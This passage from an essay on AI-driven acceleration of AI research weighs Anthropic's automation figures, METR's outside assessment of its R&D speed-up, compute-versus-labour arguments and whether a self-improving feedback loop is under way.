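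These figures concern text that people had already written, but companies also buy new work. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade training material, said in 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or roughly $550 million a year. The Information reported the same year that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following twelve months. Anthropic may not have spent that money, and Mercor has an interest in looking large, so neither figure establishes what any one AI company spent. But both fit Peter McIntyre's account, mentioned earlier, that human expertise limits how fast his company, Trajectory Labs, can build environments.

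Spending also shows only that companies think the data are worth the price. A company in a close race might pay a lot for data that improve its model by 5 per cent, even if its model would have improved quickly without them.

AI companies can replace some purchases with computing power. Suppose a model attempts 100,000 programming tasks 64 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. It produces 64 billion tokens, about 300 times Dwarkesh's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood. The model then trains on the attempts that pass the tests. The company still needs a source for the tasks and their tests, which are largely what the environment companies sell for now.

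### Anthropic's automation figures

Anthropic has published the most about how far its own models have taken over its research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Anthropic counted this itself, and the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work. For example, a researcher might spend a week deciding which experiment to run, then two minutes asking Claude for the 400 lines of code that run it.

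According to the same post, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates what this implies about a researcher's total output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and finds that coding agents alone more than double output in every standard economic model he tried. The assumption matters because a model can easily write 80 lines where a person would have written 30. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

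Anthropic's index of research automation is meant to measure more than code. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measurement has some of the weaknesses of a self-judging loop. If the rating model tends to overestimate a Claude agent's contribution, a new version may do the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. But the tasks that people hand over last are presumably the hardest to automate, so the early growth may be a poor guide to later progress.

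A speed-up task that Anthropic gives its models has a much better check, because a clock determines the result. The model receives a program that trains a small language model, and has to make the program run faster without changing what it does. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made it about three times faster, and Opus 4.5, released six months later, made it about 16 times faster. The task runs entirely on a computer, and the results are good evidence that models can do this kind of engineering alone. But a faster program only lets a company run more experiments, and someone still has to choose them.

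### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

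METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

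The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The figure also depends on which models are included. The system card Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People who track only public models would therefore see less of the acceleration.

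METR also lists ways its estimate could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later period look fast. In the other direction, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model was in practice.

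Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own survey on AI use that month also shows how much the wording matters. Respondents said that AI tools had made them three times as fast at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026).

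The public can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and the conclusions did depend on it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should for a question this important. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might remain unsure.

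Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and they would apply whether the redacted evidence supported or weakened METR's estimate.

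In a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

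### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

An AI assistant can make researchers much faster but speed up overall progress only a little. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

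A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this easier to see:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power for research and development. If L rises 1.6-fold and C doesn't change, software progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. If software accounts for 70 per cent of all progress, overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. With the staff's figure of 12, software progress becomes almost four times as fast and overall progress about three times as fast. This is at the top of METR's range, so either the staff overestimate their speed-up or something limits its effect more than the formula allows for.

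In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the formula to dispute the 80 per cent figure. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

If computing power (C) stayed on its old trend, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the pace of software progress. Doubling labour is enough if computing power doubles too. Doubling labour alone would have sped up progress by only 46 per cent, so the extra computing power accounts for the other 54 percentage points.

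METR is confident that faster growth in *training* computing power didn't cause the acceleration. This doesn't refute Tadepalli's argument, which also concerns the computing power used for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of it. A company could therefore expand its experiments considerably without using more computing power to train its models.

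AI's share of the increase also depends on the question one asks. Without AI, the company would have had less reason to buy the extra computers, so one could attribute the whole increase to AI. If one asks instead what would have happened had the company been unable to buy them, AI's share is much smaller. The second question is more relevant to a self-contained system, which can't obtain new chips and so gets only the 46 per cent, at least until it finds ways to use its old chips better.

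### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether an AI can take a piece of research from an open question to a result that experts accept, which benchmarks and surveys don't show. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents couldn't recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When the team repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

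The study separates engineering from research quality, which automation figures tend to combine. An agent that did all the engineering would score very well on the share of code it wrote, but in these cases that wasn't enough to produce acceptable research. The judges had written the papers themselves, so they were well placed to notice a weak argument or a missing comparison. They may also have preferred their own approach and been harder on a different one.

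Two cases are very few, since agents that succeeded on 30 per cent of such questions would still fail both attempts about half the time. The study also tested agents working alone, whereas most of the acceleration METR describes comes from people and AI working together. So both findings can easily be right, and Anthropic could double its pace with agents that can't yet finish a paper. McCandlish similarly says METR's report found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

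### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next, so a single doubling of the pace doesn't qualify. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. METR's later assessment weakens the claim that the loop has almost no effect, but it doesn't directly measure the strength Naam meant. Comparing the average rates before and after October 2025 can't show whether the pace is still rising. METR mentions signs that some rates have increased further, and it found no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic removed much of the detail. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, the part of the loop that runs through AI is also weaker than METR's 80 per cent suggests.

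In Forethought's forecast, Davidson expected overall AI progress to be about twice as fast once AI reached parity with human researchers. By METR's figure, Anthropic seems to have reached roughly that pace while people still led most of its research. Perhaps Davidson underestimated how much a good AI assistant helps, in which case parity could bring a much larger speed-up. Or extra computers and other causes may account for more of the present acceleration than METR thinks, which would make the agreement between the numbers a coincidence.

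Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* responds to benchmark-based forecasts in general. From records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than the benchmark trends predicted. He attributes this partly to benchmarks including only tasks whose success can be tested mechanically, which favours tidy tasks over the confusing ones common in everyday work.

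METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks, so the two claims could both be right if AI is improving quickly wherever a program can check the answer and more slowly elsewhere. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records, so he can't rule out that its internal work has sped up more than OpenAI's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

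### Automation without isolation

All these figures describe who does the work or how fast it goes, so they can indicate how autonomous a system is but not how isolated it is. A company could score equally high on the automation index whether its agents buy hospital records and test each new model on last week's customer complaints or work in a sealed data centre using only the files they started with.

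The distinction also applies to METR's finding on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or good ideas would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident. Anthropic could still depend on outside data, because a company can avoid a shortage by buying all the data it needs. The finding supports the intermediate view, which requires only that new data arrive fast enough, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if new data stopped arriving.

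Outside input could even raise the automation figures. If Anthropic paid outside experts to build a thousand environments that teach research skills, and Claude then led more of the research, the index would show greater autonomy even though the experts' work had made it possible.

An AI company could measure this dependence by training two successors to the same model, with the same computing power and the same AI researchers. The researchers for one successor would have all the data, environments and user records that arrived in the past six months, while those for the other would have only what the company already held and whatever they could generate. People who had worked on neither successor would then test both on new tasks from many fields. If the successor trained without the new material kept up in programming but fell behind in accounting, that would support the distinction between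 fields with easy, exact checks and fields without them. The company would have to repeat the test over several generations, because a large stock of old data could hide the need for new data at first.
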